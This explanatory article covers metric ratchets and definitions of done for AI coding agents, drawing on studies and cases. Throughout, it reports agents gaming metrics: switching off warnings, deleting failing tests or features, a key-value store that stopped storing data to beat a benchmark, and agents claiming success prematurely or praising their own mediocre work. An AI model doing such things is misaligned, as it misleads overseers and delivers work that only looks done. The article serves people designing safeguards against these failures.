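# Metric Ratchets and Definitions of Done for AI Agent Work

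## What a metric ratchet and a definition of done are

A metric ratchet and a definition of done are two rules that a person can set before giving engineering work to an AI agent. The definition of done lists the conditions under which the work counts as finished. Under a metric ratchet, the agent keeps a change only if it improves a chosen measurement, such as a program's running time, and otherwise undoes it. Software teams applied both rules to human programmers years before agents could write code. But an agent may work for hours with nobody watching, and the person who set the task often sees only the final result.

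### What an agent does when left alone

An agent here is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison, 2025, *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*), mostly by writing and running code. The model outputs a request, such as to read a file, make an edit, or run a test. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text from which the model generates its next step. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another request. Many people now wrap a second loop around this one. *The Coming Loop* describes how the harness can send another message or start a new session, so that work continues after the model would otherwise have declared the task finished.

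Willison takes the words "to achieve a goal" to imply a stopping condition, and an instruction such as "keep improving this" doesn't have one. An agent told to keep improving a small web shop could make the pages load faster, add a search box, tidy the code or write more tests. Each is an improvement by some standard, but some conflict, since the search box may slow the pages down. The instruction doesn't rank these improvements, and the shop could always be improved further, so the agent has to judge for itself what to improve and when to stop.

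That judgement has a mixed record. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini ran 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude in an endless loop until they had written a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. When agents chose their own work, they mostly took up the next most obvious problem. They had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests instead of making progress. Carlini put most of his own effort into tests and feedback, because the loop helps only if the model can tell what counts as progress.

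Agents also stop too soon, and Dotta (2026) writes in *What Does Done Even Mean?* that they "are great at finishing the wrong thing." Anthropic found that some models began wrapping up as they neared what they took to be their context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this strongly, but the later Opus 4.5 largely did not. Anthropic also found that agents tended to praise their own work when asked to grade it, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. In one trial, a single agent built an application for making retro video games. It looked right when opened, but the characters in the games did not respond to any key.

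### The definition of done

The term "definition of done" comes from Scrum, a method by which small teams build products in stretches of a month or less, called sprints. Each sprint should yield at least one usable addition to the product, called an increment. Schwaber and Sutherland (2020), in *The Scrum Guide*, call the definition of done "a formal description of the state of the Increment" when it meets the product's quality measures. Under the guide's rules, if a piece of work doesn't meet the definition, the team can't release it or even show it at the review near the end of the sprint, and the work goes back on the list of things to do.

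In agent work, a definition of done is a statement, written before work starts, of the observable conditions under which the work counts as finished. It tends to apply to a single task, whereas a Scrum team writes one for a whole product and holds every item to it. "Observable" means that a second person, or a program, could check the condition without asking the agent. For example, "The importer reads all 200 sample files without an error" is observable, but "The file importer is robust" is not. OpenAI's guide to setting goals for its coding agent, Codex, similarly calls for stating what to achieve, what not to change, how to check progress and when to stop.

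The definition also has to specify which kind of "done" it means. In Dotta's example, an agent opens a pull request (a proposal to merge new code into a project), passes the tests, closes the issue and comments that it looks done. "Done" could mean ready to merge, ready to put into service or ready to announce to customers, and a single tick in a task list can't show which.

### The metric ratchet

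A mechanical ratchet is a wheel that turns one way and locks against turning back. Programmers borrowed the word for a way of handling problems in old code. Suppose a project produces 3,000 compiler warnings, which are messages about code that is legal but suspicious. A rule of "no warnings" would block all other work until every warning was dealt with, and with no rule the number grows. A ratchet sets the limit at the current number and lowers it whenever the number falls. *Threshold Test* (2013), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends this especially to teams whose code is in poor condition at the start.

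In *Of Rats and Ratchets*, matklad (2024) recommends adding a ratchet before fixing any existing violations. Suppose every file should open with an explanatory comment, but hardly any do. A test compares the undocumented files with a stored list of known offenders. At first the list includes every existing file without a comment, so nothing has improved yet, but every new file must have one. Notion, which makes note-taking software, instead stores a table of how many violations of each rule are permitted in each file. Sardesai and Teton-Landis, in *How we evolve code*, explain that fixing a violation automatically lowers the permitted number, while a new violation blocks the change. Programmers need approval to raise a number.

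jml (2019), in *Fail coverage based on absolute number of uncovered lines*, wanted a check on the number of lines that no test runs, which would fail if the number rose or fell. Failing when the number falls makes the contributor write the new, lower number into the build script, which locks in the gain. Otherwise, a project that went from 100 untested lines to 80 could drift back to 100 and still pass.

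For the same reason, a ratchet needs to compare each new result with the best value so far, which may not be the latest. In *Support for ratcheting*, a feature request for the Jenkins build server, a user asked for it to store the highest test coverage so far and fail any build below it. JetBrains' *Fail build on metric change in TeamCity 7.0* (2011) offers a choice of earlier builds to compare with, including the last successful build and the last finished one. Comparing with the last finished build can let the metric get worse, because a build that fails for having too many warnings has still finished, so the next build is compared with the worse number and passes.

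Most of these checks only forbid getting worse, so the count of an unwanted pattern can stay at 28 forever unless somebody works to reduce it. A comment in a ratchet script from Google contains the mistaken inference that since the count can only go down, all instances will eventually be gone. Greiner's *Continuous Code Improvement Using Ratcheting* requires each change to make the code better in at least one respect, as well as not making it worse overall. The ratchet for agents keeps this stricter requirement.

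Stated formally, let m be the metric, with higher values better, and let b be the best version so far. The agent proposes a version x. The rule is:

accept x only if m(x) > m(b)

If x passes, it becomes the new b. Otherwise, the agent discards x and keeps b. Repeating this process gives the keep-or-revert loop. Each accepted change raises the recorded value m(b), and each rejected change leaves it the same, so the value never falls, however bad the proposals are. This guarantee requires m to stay the same function throughout and to give the same version the same score each time. If somebody alters the evaluator (the code, data and tests that produce the metric) during the loop, the old and new scores are no longer comparable and the guarantee no longer holds.

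Let v be the true value of a version, meaning how good it is for the person who wanted the work. The proof doesn't use v, so it establishes nothing about v. If m and v are on the same scale, we can write m(x) = v(x) + e(x), where e is the part of the score that comes from something other than real value. A change that adds 8 to e and takes 3 from v raises m by 5, and the rule accepts it just as it would accept a change that adds 5 to v alone. Concluding that v also rose requires the further premise that m tracks v, meaning that a higher m goes with a higher v for the kinds of change the agent will actually try.

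A small invented example shows both halves. A program produces 12 compiler warnings: 3 about unused variables, 7 about careless number conversions and 2 about other things. It also has four real bugs: three of the seven conversions lose digits, and the program crashes on an empty file, which produces no warning. The metric is the negative of the number of warnings, so fewer warnings give a higher score. The agent makes five proposals.

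| Proposed change | Warnings before | Warnings after | Decision | Bugs in the version kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete three unused variables | 12 | 9 | keep | 4 |
| Stop the crash on empty files, in new code that triggers two warnings | 9 | 11 | revert | 4 |
| Rewrite three conversions, one of which was losing digits | 9 | 6 | keep | 3 |
| Split a long function in two | 6 | 6 | revert | 3 |
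| Switch off conversion warnings in the compiler's settings | 6 | 2 | keep | 3 |

The recorded count runs 12, 9, 9, 6, 6, 2 and never rises. Ten of the twelve warnings and one of the four bugs are gone. The rule rejected the only proposal that fixed the crash and kept the one that just hid four warnings, two of which pointed to real bugs. It also rejected a proposal that shortened some functions, because the count stayed at 6, although the shorter functions might have been easier to read.

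### Which way is forward, and when to stop

In the warnings example, the ratchet determines only which changes count as progress. At zero warnings, no proposal could improve the metric, but the loop would keep proposing and reverting changes until somebody switched it off. A definition of done for the same job might require that the compiler reports no warnings, all existing tests pass, and the compiler's settings are the same as at the start. This gives the agent a stopping point. The last two conditions are also constraints, which every accepted change must meet regardless of its effect on the metric. With constraints, the loop accepts x only if m(x) > m(b) and x meets all of them, so the fifth proposal fails immediately.

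A limit on time or money also ends a run, but reaching it doesn't mean the work is done. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) gives the possible endings separate names, such as success, blocked, stalled and exhausted, so an agent that runs out of budget can't record the run as a success.

Some tasks need only one of the two rules. Anthropic offers a command that keeps Claude working until a stated condition holds. One of its examples is moving a module to a new interface until all the code that calls it compiles and the tests pass. This task has a definition of done but no ratchet. A ratchet on the number of compile errors could block the move, because the natural first step, changing the interface, may break every caller at once and would then be reverted. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent edits a model-training script and keeps the changes that improve the result.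 As charleslow describes it in *karpathy/autoresearch*, this is a ratchet with no definition of done, since the instructions include "never stop", though Fortune (2026) reports that they include a stopping criterion.

### When the number and the goal come apart

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the person wants, and nearly every metric is one. Warnings and test coverage, for example, both stand in for bugs. jml's request shows how much the exact choice of proxy can matter. If a project has 1,000 lines, 900 of them tested, and someone deletes 500 tested lines that nobody needs, coverage drops from 90% to 80%, and a ratchet on the percentage rejects the clean-up. The number of untested lines is still 100, so a check that forbids only an increase in that number allows it. Better counting doesn't remove Greiner's wider worry that a ratchet can enforce only what static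 measurements pick up, and might leave a tidy codebase with the same underlying problems.

Goodhart's law is the general form of that worry. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Before anyone targets the warning count, a low count is decent evidence of careful code, because careful programmers produce fewer warnings. Once an agent works to lower the count, a low count can also come from shortcuts. Metric gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means improving the score without serving the metric's purpose, as the fifth proposal did. It requires no bad intent. The ratchet keeps any change that scores better, so if gaming the metric is easier than doing the work, gamed changes will pile up.

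Held-out tests are one way to find out whether this has happened. The agent can run and optimize against the visible tests, but the person hides others from it and uses them only to judge the result. The gap is the score on the visible tests minus the score on the held-out ones. If an agent's program passes 96% of the visible tests and 71% of comparable held-out tests, the gap is 25 points, and much of the visible score probably reflects those particular tests more than the job. Carlini's compiler builds Linux and passed 99% of most of the test suites he tried it on. But when Modular, an AI software company, reviewed the code, it found several design choices that looked aimed at passing tests, and doubted that the compiler would do well far outside those tests. A program can have a small gap and still fail at the job, because held-out tests are a proxy too. If both sets leave out empty files,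 a program that crashes on them can score 100% on each.

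## Writing the definition of done before the agent starts

A test can check a case such as an empty file only if somebody has thought of it and written it down first. When a request is a sentence or two, the agent fills in the missing conditions itself, and the person may not learn what it assumed until the work is finished. The agent may guess a detail wrongly, build something that fits the words but not the purpose, keep working without getting closer to a result, or stop at something that only looks finished, all of which happened in one well-documented project.

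### A browser built to loose instructions

In late 2025 and early 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had AI agents build a web browser. Lin, the engineer behind the project, recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases* first asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan, then repeatedly prompting it to "keep going". The model lost track of what it was doing and often stopped to announce success when it was far from finished. Lin then switched to OpenAI's models and built a system in which planning agents hand out tasks to hundreds of workers.

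That kept the work moving, though not always in a useful direction. The instructions were to implement the web's published specifications but didn't rank them, so agents worked in depth on features that few websites use. An early version without JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, had a design that couldn't grow into a full browser. Lin blames the initial specification for this.

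The agents also had to guess what "from scratch" meant. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that the instructions had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. The agents used Taffy, an existing library that handles much of page layout. One agent added a ready-made JavaScript engine because other agents were still working on the browser's own. For a later run, Lin listed the libraries that agents must not use, which solved the problem.

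Cursor announced the project on 14 January 2026 as "building a web browser from scratch", with over a million lines of code written in about a week. Its chief executive posted that the browser "kind of works", and the post drew more than 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Two days after the announcement, a programmer tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. The programmer reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) that none of the last 100 or so commits (saved changes) compiled cleanly, that the project's automatic checks were failing, and that Cursor had published no working version or build instructions.

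embedding-shapes suspected that the browser had never compiled at all, but the evidence for that is weak. Lin had deliberately let agents commit small errors, because requiring correct code at every commit brought the whole system to a halt. At the peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, the last 100 would cover only six minutes of work. Within days Cursor had added build instructions, and Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working browser. It displayed Google's home page with a huge plus icon floating near the search button. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, Oliver Medhurst, a software engineer formerly at Mozilla, found it impressive that the browser worked at all, but called it bloated and "definitely not a good browser engine".

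Whether the project succeeded depends on what it was for. Lin wanted to find out whether a very large number of agents could work together, never meant anyone to use the browser, and was pleased with the result. Many readers of the announcement wanted to know whether the agents had built a working browser. embedding-shapes proposed a minimum standard for that: the code compiles, and the browser can display a trivial web page. Both conditions take minutes to check and would have fit in one line of the instructions. Lin has since suggested a similar approach, in which an agent regularly cleans up a separate release version until it passes its checks.

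### Experiments with vague tasks

Cursor's project had no comparison run with better instructions, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from vagueness. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of vagueness directly, using 500 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. A language model cut each report down to a vague summary. Agents then tried to fix the bugs under three conditions: with the full report, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user who had the full report and answered questions.

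Every model did worst with only the summary, and significantly better when it asked questions. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

The agents in that experiment had to ask questions. When the researchers instead gave agents a mix of full and vague reports and told them they could ask if anything was unclear, the agents often didn't ask. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the vague reports, and Sonnet 3.5 asked nothing about 81%. Telling the agents that questions were critical to success cut Sonnet 4's figure to 18%, but Llama then asked about nearly every report, vague or not, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording.

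The best questions were few and easy for the user to answer. The two Sonnet models asked roughly four questions per task, because they read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't learn from it. DeepSeek asked about implementation details that a user often wouldn't know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) likewise bases its training method for such questions on how much an answer affects the result and whether the user can give it.

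Those models are now old, and fixing a bug in existing code is a fairly narrow task. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested newer models on 100 larger jobs, based on software that clients had commissioned on the freelance site Upwork for at least $4,000 each. The agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client, and then builds the software with no further help. A job succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67%. The other eight models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, Qwen-3.8 Max, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash and Kimi K3) scored between 39% and 63%.

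For two of the weaker models, the researchers also varied how much the agent could find out:

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column probably makes vague requests look worse than they are. The tests depend on how the program starts and what form its output takes, so an agent that never learns these details can fail with otherwise good software. The differences of 26 and 32 points between asking questions and having the full requirements are harder to explain this way, because the agents had instructions to ask about such details. A round of questions is therefore a poor substitute for a complete description.

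The agents also misunderstood some of the answers, describing a requirement wrongly in about 3% to 6% of cases after the client had fully explained it. When an agent described a requirement correctly, its code passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when the description was wrong. Asking an agent to restate the requirements before it starts therefore looks like an easy way to catch misunderstandings early.

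In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at which missing information does the most harm. They took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and kept to all the constraints, including any left out of the instructions.

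| What was unclear | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

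The agent usually failed to finish when the goal was missing, which a person would probably notice. When the constraints were missing, it finished as often as usual but broke a rule every time it finished. This result is partly a product of the design, since the researchers supplied tools that broke the hidden rules, and no agent can be expected to obey a rule it has never seen. It still fairly represents what happens when someone forgets to mention that a database is off limits.

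Answering agents' questions would do little to fix this, because they seldom asked about constraints. Nobody answered questions in these runs, but the researchers estimated the effect of giving complete information to every agent that asked. Success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% with a missing goal, but only from zero to 3.2% with missing constraints. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers 69 kinds of task in deploying and running software. Agents acted on the wrong target mostly because the instruction didn't clearly identify the right one, and hints about how much damage an action could do had little effect.

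### A database that stored nothing

A request can also be clear and still leave out something essential. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) reports an example that the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica gave at a conference that year. An agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the store about six times faster, and the store passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing data.

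The trick depended on how the benchmark, the program that measured the speed, generated its values. It used a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. The agent's version of the store kept only the seed and recomputed each value when the benchmark read it, which was quicker than saving the value and looking it up. A real customer's data doesn't come from a seed, so the store would have lost it.

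*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which Stoica co-wrote, traces this to two gaps. The requirement gap is between what people want and what they have written down. Here, nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. The model gap is between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use ("model" here means a picture of the environment, not an AI model). The benchmark used predictable values, while real values can be anything.

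Fixing only one gap would have left the other open. If the team had added the storage requirement but kept the predictable values, the tests still couldn't have distinguished a store that keeps data from one that recomputes it. With unpredictable values but no written requirement, recomputing the data would have failed, but a store that loses everything in a power cut might still have passed. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend fixing both. For a definition of done, this means specifying the test conditions as well as the result.

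For a small enough job, both gaps can close. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and one can check them all, though this wouldn't show how much power the circuit uses. Krentsel and colleagues argue that for most software, nobody can certify that the gaps are closed, partly because people leave out what seems too obvious to mention. They admit, for example, that they didn't write down that a store must store data.

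They suggest having reviewers look for ways to meet every written requirement while defeating its purpose. In another of their cases, an optimizer had to balance work among a language model's "experts", sub-networks that each handle part of the input. It improved its score by sending some experts no work, which this kind of review might have caught. Agents can help with the search, for instance by finding cases where two reasonable readings of the request lead to different behaviour, but a person has to choose between the readings.

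### The parts of a definition

A definition that guards against these failures has six parts:

- the end state
- the command or other evidence that will show it
- what must not change
- what is out of scope
- when to stop and report failure
- who decides whether the work is done

The evidence should include which inputs and machine were used, because of the model gap. "The tests pass" doesn't specify which tests ran, on what data, or on which machine.

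Constraints on what must not change deserve the most care, because a missing one is hard to see in the result. Huang and colleagues advise users to state permitted operations and access to data first. Lin also found that boundaries, such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations", work better than reminding agents to finish.

The out-of-scope line covers work the agent shouldn't do even if it would be an improvement. For Cursor's browser, it could have excluded rarely used web features.

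The line on stopping sets a limit on time or attempts and lists what the agent should report if it reaches that limit, so that the agent has an acceptable way to finish without succeeding.

Someone has to settle the questions the definition of done leaves open. If that person isn't available, Krentsel and colleagues would limit the agent to reversible actions, such as changes to an isolated copy.

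### Rewriting a vague request

Suppose a team lead wants to ask an agent to "make our test suite faster and clean up the code." The request doesn't specify how much faster, on which machine, or which code. The quickest way to speed up a test suite is to delete the slow tests. "Clean" is even vaguer, because two programmers could disagree about whether the same code is clean.

It helps to ask what prompted the request. Say the answer is that programmers wait 14 minutes for the build server to run the tests before they can merge a change, and that someone recently fixed a bug in one copy of a login routine and missed the other two. The definition can then be quite short:

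| Part | Line in the definition | Wrong result it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| End state | The full suite finishes within 7 minutes on the build server, and the tests share one login routine instead of three. | A suite that is five seconds faster, or faster only on the agent's own machine |
| Evidence | Five runs of `make test` on the build server, each from a fresh copy of the final code and each within 7 minutes. A search for the two old login routines finds nothing. | One lucky run, or a run that reuses saved results |
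| Must not change | All 1,240 tests still run and pass, with the same checks inside them. Tests that use the real database still use it. Each of the last ten bugs the team fixed, put back one at a time, still makes a test fail. | Slow tests deleted, skipped or emptied |
| Out of scope | Product code, new libraries, and the build server's hardware. The agent lists other untidy code but leaves it alone. | A bigger server bill, or a rewrite of half the product |
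| Stop and report | Stop after six hours, or when any further saving would break a line above. Report the best time reached and where the remaining minutes go. | Endless work on the last few seconds, or a false report of success |
| Who decides | The build maintainer accepts the work, and only the maintainer may change these lines. | An agent that approves its own work or relaxes the target |

The line about old bugs does the most to protect what the team wants, because a test suite exists to catch bugs and one that catches nothing can still be extremely fast. The definition also narrows "Clean up the code" to a single repair that anyone can verify. If the team lead wanted more than that, the team can find out before the agent starts.

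The definition still has gaps. An agent could shorten the pauses in which tests wait for a slow service, causing one run in fifty to fail for no good reason. Five runs would probably not reveal this. The maintainer could require more runs or forbid changes to the pauses, but at some point, writing another line of the definition takes more effort than dealing with the problem it would prevent.

### How much detail is worth writing

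Writing a detailed definition takes a person's time, and Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgement to become the scarce resource as code gets cheaper. On a short job it may be easier to stay with the agent and correct it. After criticizing Cursor's browser, embedding-shapes built a much smaller one in three days by steering a single agent. It came to 20,000 lines. Willison (2026) notes in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it used no outside Rust libraries, which Cursor's agents had failed to avoid. This isn't a fair test of the two methods, since the smaller browser had a narrower aim and its author could learn from Cursor's mistakes. But it suggests that a written definition matters most when nobody will be watching. Lin also thinks long runs justify more time on the instructions, because any flaw in them gets multiplied.

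The conditions in a long specification can conflict with each other. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a strict limit on response time alongside a rule to encrypt every request, with no indication of which matters more. Six conditions make 15 pairs that could conflict, and forty make 780. Where a conflict is likely, it's worth writing down which condition takes priority.

A long list may also narrow what the agent attempts. Lin warns against a "checkbox mentality" in larger tasks, because agents concentrate on the listed items and neglect everything else. This problem applies more to a list of steps than to a list of boundaries. The test-suite definition, for example, leaves the agent to decide how to save the seven minutes. Explaining the purpose also helps the agent handle cases the list doesn't cover.

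I expect stronger models to need less explanation of ordinary engineering, but just as much about the rules of a particular organization. When Claude Sonnet 4 had only a vague bug report, it made up for some of the missing information by exploring the code and trying several solutions, at a much higher cost. But a model's skill at carrying out a complete specification doesn't guarantee that it can fill in a poor one. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna were the best of the five models when they had full information and the worst two, on average, when something was unclear or missing. Some facts also can't be inferred from general knowledge, however capable the model. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of whether a deleted file should stay deleted after someone restores a backup, which only the people responsible for the system can decide.

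The objection I find most convincing is that people discover some requirements only by seeing the work. A company might realize that it wants human approval for large refunds only after an agent has paid one out. SWE-Clar draws on Upwork conversations in which clients revealed requirements after the initial request. On average, 69% of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Early questions could catch most of them, but nearly a third came later.

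The definition will probably have to change, and the safest time to change it is between runs. Cursor's system accepted no new instructions during a run, so Lin revised the instructions before the next one. If a revision changes the metric, someone must measure the current best version again with the new metric.

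## Choosing a metric that tracks the goal

A definition of done can have ten conditions, but a metric ratchet compares versions on a single number. A poorly chosen metric can stall the agent because real progress doesn't change the score, or it can reward the agent for changes that nobody wants.

### What a ratchet needs from a metric

The metric has to determine which of any two versions is better, or whether they are equal. "Fast and light on memory" doesn't determine whether a version that answers in 100 milliseconds using 600 MB is better than one that takes 150 milliseconds using 400 MB. Having a language model compare versions in pairs may not settle it either, because its choices can form a cycle, which scores on a single scale can't. The model could pick B over A, C over B and then A over C, and the loop would accept every change and end up back at A.

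The metric also has to change when the work gets slightly better. Suppose a program won't start until 20 separate bugs are fixed, and the metric is whether it starts. Fixing one bug leaves the score at zero, so the ratchet undoes the fix. The agent can make progress only by fixing all 20 in a single proposal. The usual solution is to replace the one big pass-or-fail check with many small ones. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score.

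A graded score can still stop separating candidates when they all score near the top. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who build agents that rewrite their own code, found that a long search against a fixed evaluation eventually stalled because every candidate scored about the same. Their evaluator can now get stricter at set checkpoints. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, and the system then erases every score the old one gave.

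The measurement must be fast because the loop repeats it for every proposal. An eight-hour night allows at most 96 attempts if each measurement takes five minutes, and four if each takes two hours. Carlini gave the agents on the compiler project a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could tell exactly when it had broken something. The score must also be repeatable. If timings vary by 5% from run to run, the ratchet will keep some changes that scored better only by chance.

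Finally, the metric has to cover what matters, and many test suites cover less than their owners might assume. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found that projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines, so their pass rate would probably have been the same whether the change was good or bad.

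A metric is worth trying out before the run. Measuring the same version twice shows how long the measurement takes and how much it varies. Scoring a few versions whose order is obvious tests the other properties. These could be the current version, one with a small known improvement, and one with a fault that users would notice. If the faulty version scores as well as the current one, the metric leaves out something important.

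### Numbers that improve for the wrong reasons

The pass rate is the most common metric for agent work, and deleting failing tests raises it. If 90 of 100 tests pass and the agent deletes the ten that fail, the rate goes from 90% to 100%. Counting passing tests instead removes that incentive, but then the agent can raise the count by adding trivial tests.

In everyday projects, agents don't seem especially prone to deleting tests. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. After adjusting for the size of the change, the odds that a pull request deleted tests were 23% to 49% lower when an agent had taken part than when there was no sign of one. But developers had also worked on the changes involving agents, and somebody had accepted them, so the result is weak evidence about an unattended agent whose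 only goal is a higher pass rate.

Percentages also mislead when they exclude failures. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports that test suites written by DeepSeek's models averaged nearly 100% coverage, counting only the suites that ran. The suites didn't run for 75% to 93% of the classes (units of code) they were written to test.

An agent can lower a warning count by switching warnings off, either in the compiler's settings, as in the earlier example, or sometimes with a single comment. The code checker SonarQube, for instance, ignores any line marked with the comment NOSONAR. Another marker silences one rule throughout a class, and *CodeCureAgent* (2025) cautions that this can hide warnings about code added to the class later. Banning these markers would be too strict, because some warnings are false alarms. CodeCureAgent, a system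 that repairs warnings, first decides whether each one is real and suppresses only those it judges false. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that clear type errors (mismatches such as using text where the code needs a number) from old JavaScript projects. If an agent can't clear an error without changing what the program does, it suppresses the error, and if the cause is a real bug, it also marks the place for a person to review.

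Tests that check nothing can still raise test coverage, the share of lines that the tests run. For example, a test can call a function that calculates a price and ignore the result. Coverage goes up because every line of the function runs, and the test passes even if the price is wrong. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), Meta's TestGen-LLM accepts a new test only if it builds, passes reliably and raises coverage. Most candidates fail at least one of these conditions, but a test that ignores the price could meet all three.

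A mutation score is harder to raise this way. A tool plants small faults in the program, such as changing a plus to a minus, and counts how many of them make a test fail. The empty price test would miss nearly all of them. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined both metrics using 318 Java methods with known bugs. Eleven language models wrote tests for the buggy and corrected versions. When the models worked from correct code, coverage and mutation scores helped to show which models' tests would catch later bugs. But when the code already contained the bug, coverage was no longer a reliable guide, and mutation scores didn't apply, because mutation testing starts from tests that all pass, which rules out any test that exposes the existing bug. In a ratchet, either metric is therefore safer for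 guarding code that works than for finding out whether it works.

### One target plus constraints

An agent can improve any of the metrics above without serving the goal, and combining several into one score doesn't fix this. A weighted sum lets a large gain on one part offset a loss on another, even a loss that no gain should excuse. It is better to make one metric the target and turn everything else that matters into constraints.

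The target should be the quantity the person always wants more of. Memory use, for example, may only need to stay below what the server has, so it can be a constraint instead. Yes-or-no conditions also work better as constraints than as targets. "The program starts" can't show an agent gradual improvement, but it works well as a condition that no change may break.

AgenticTyper follows this pattern. It aims to reduce type errors. After each edit, a script converts the code to plain JavaScript and compares the result with the original. If they differ, the agent gets a warning that its edit changed what the program does. This check works even in projects without tests.

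In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how much difference one added constraint can make. The experiment used 25 pull requests, each adding a small feature that broke at least one of the project's rules, such as which part of the program may depend on which. Agents had to repair the violations, with five runs per pull request for each of three Claude models. Deleting the new feature also removes the violation, and Claude Fable 5.1, working alone, deleted it in 44 of 125 runs.

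Wynter then gave the agents reports from an automatic checker, which listed each violation and its location. In half of these runs, the checker also reported when an agent removed a file the pull request had added.

| Model | Feature removed, no deletion check | Feature removed, with deletion check | Sound repairs, no deletion check | Sound repairs, with deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 | 54% | 69% |
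| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 | 70% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 | 85% | 93% |

A repair counts as sound here if it compiles and keeps the feature. The rise for Fable could be chance, but the rises for the other two models probably aren't. Wynter's company sells the checker, though the scoring was separate from it. The deletion check looked only for missing or emptied files, so it missed cases where some agents kept the file but removed the code that made the feature work.

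The choice of metric affected which model looked better. With each model working alone, Fable beat Sonnet by 80% to 72% when judged only on whether the violation was gone. When the feature also had to survive, they were about level, at 45% and 47%.

The limit in a constraint should be a fixed number. If the limit is "no more than 5% more memory than the best version so far", it can rise with every accepted proposal, and ten increases of 5% in a row raise memory use by 63%.

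### Judging four changes to a search page

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to make its product search faster. The target is the median time to answer 2,000 recorded searches on one test machine. There are three constraints:

- all tests pass
- peak memory stays at or below 512 MB, which is all the server has
- the list of 320 tests, with their contents, matches a copy saved before the run

The starting version takes 200 milliseconds, uses 400 MB and passes every test. The agent proposes four changes, and the ratchet compares each with the best version so far.

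| Proposed change | Median time | Peak memory | Tests passed | Test list | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look products up in an index instead of scanning the whole catalogue | 150 ms | 430 MB | 320 of 320 | same | keep |
| Load the whole catalogue into memory | 90 ms | 700 MB | 320 of 320 | same | revert |
| Stop checking whether products are still on sale, and delete the test for this | 120 ms | 425 MB | 319 of 319 | one missing | revert |
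| Save the results of each search and reuse them for a day | 60 ms | 480 MB | 320 of 320 | same | keep |

The index is a clear improvement. Loading the whole catalogue is much faster on the test machine, but the shop's server would run out of memory. That change could easily have passed under a weighted score. With one point added for each millisecond saved and one deducted for every extra 10 MB, loading the catalogue gains 60 points and loses 27.

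The proposal to stop checking what is on sale shows why the test list needs its own constraint. The change is faster than the index version, and it meets the "all tests pass" condition because all the remaining tests pass. Only a comparison with the saved list shows that tests were removed.

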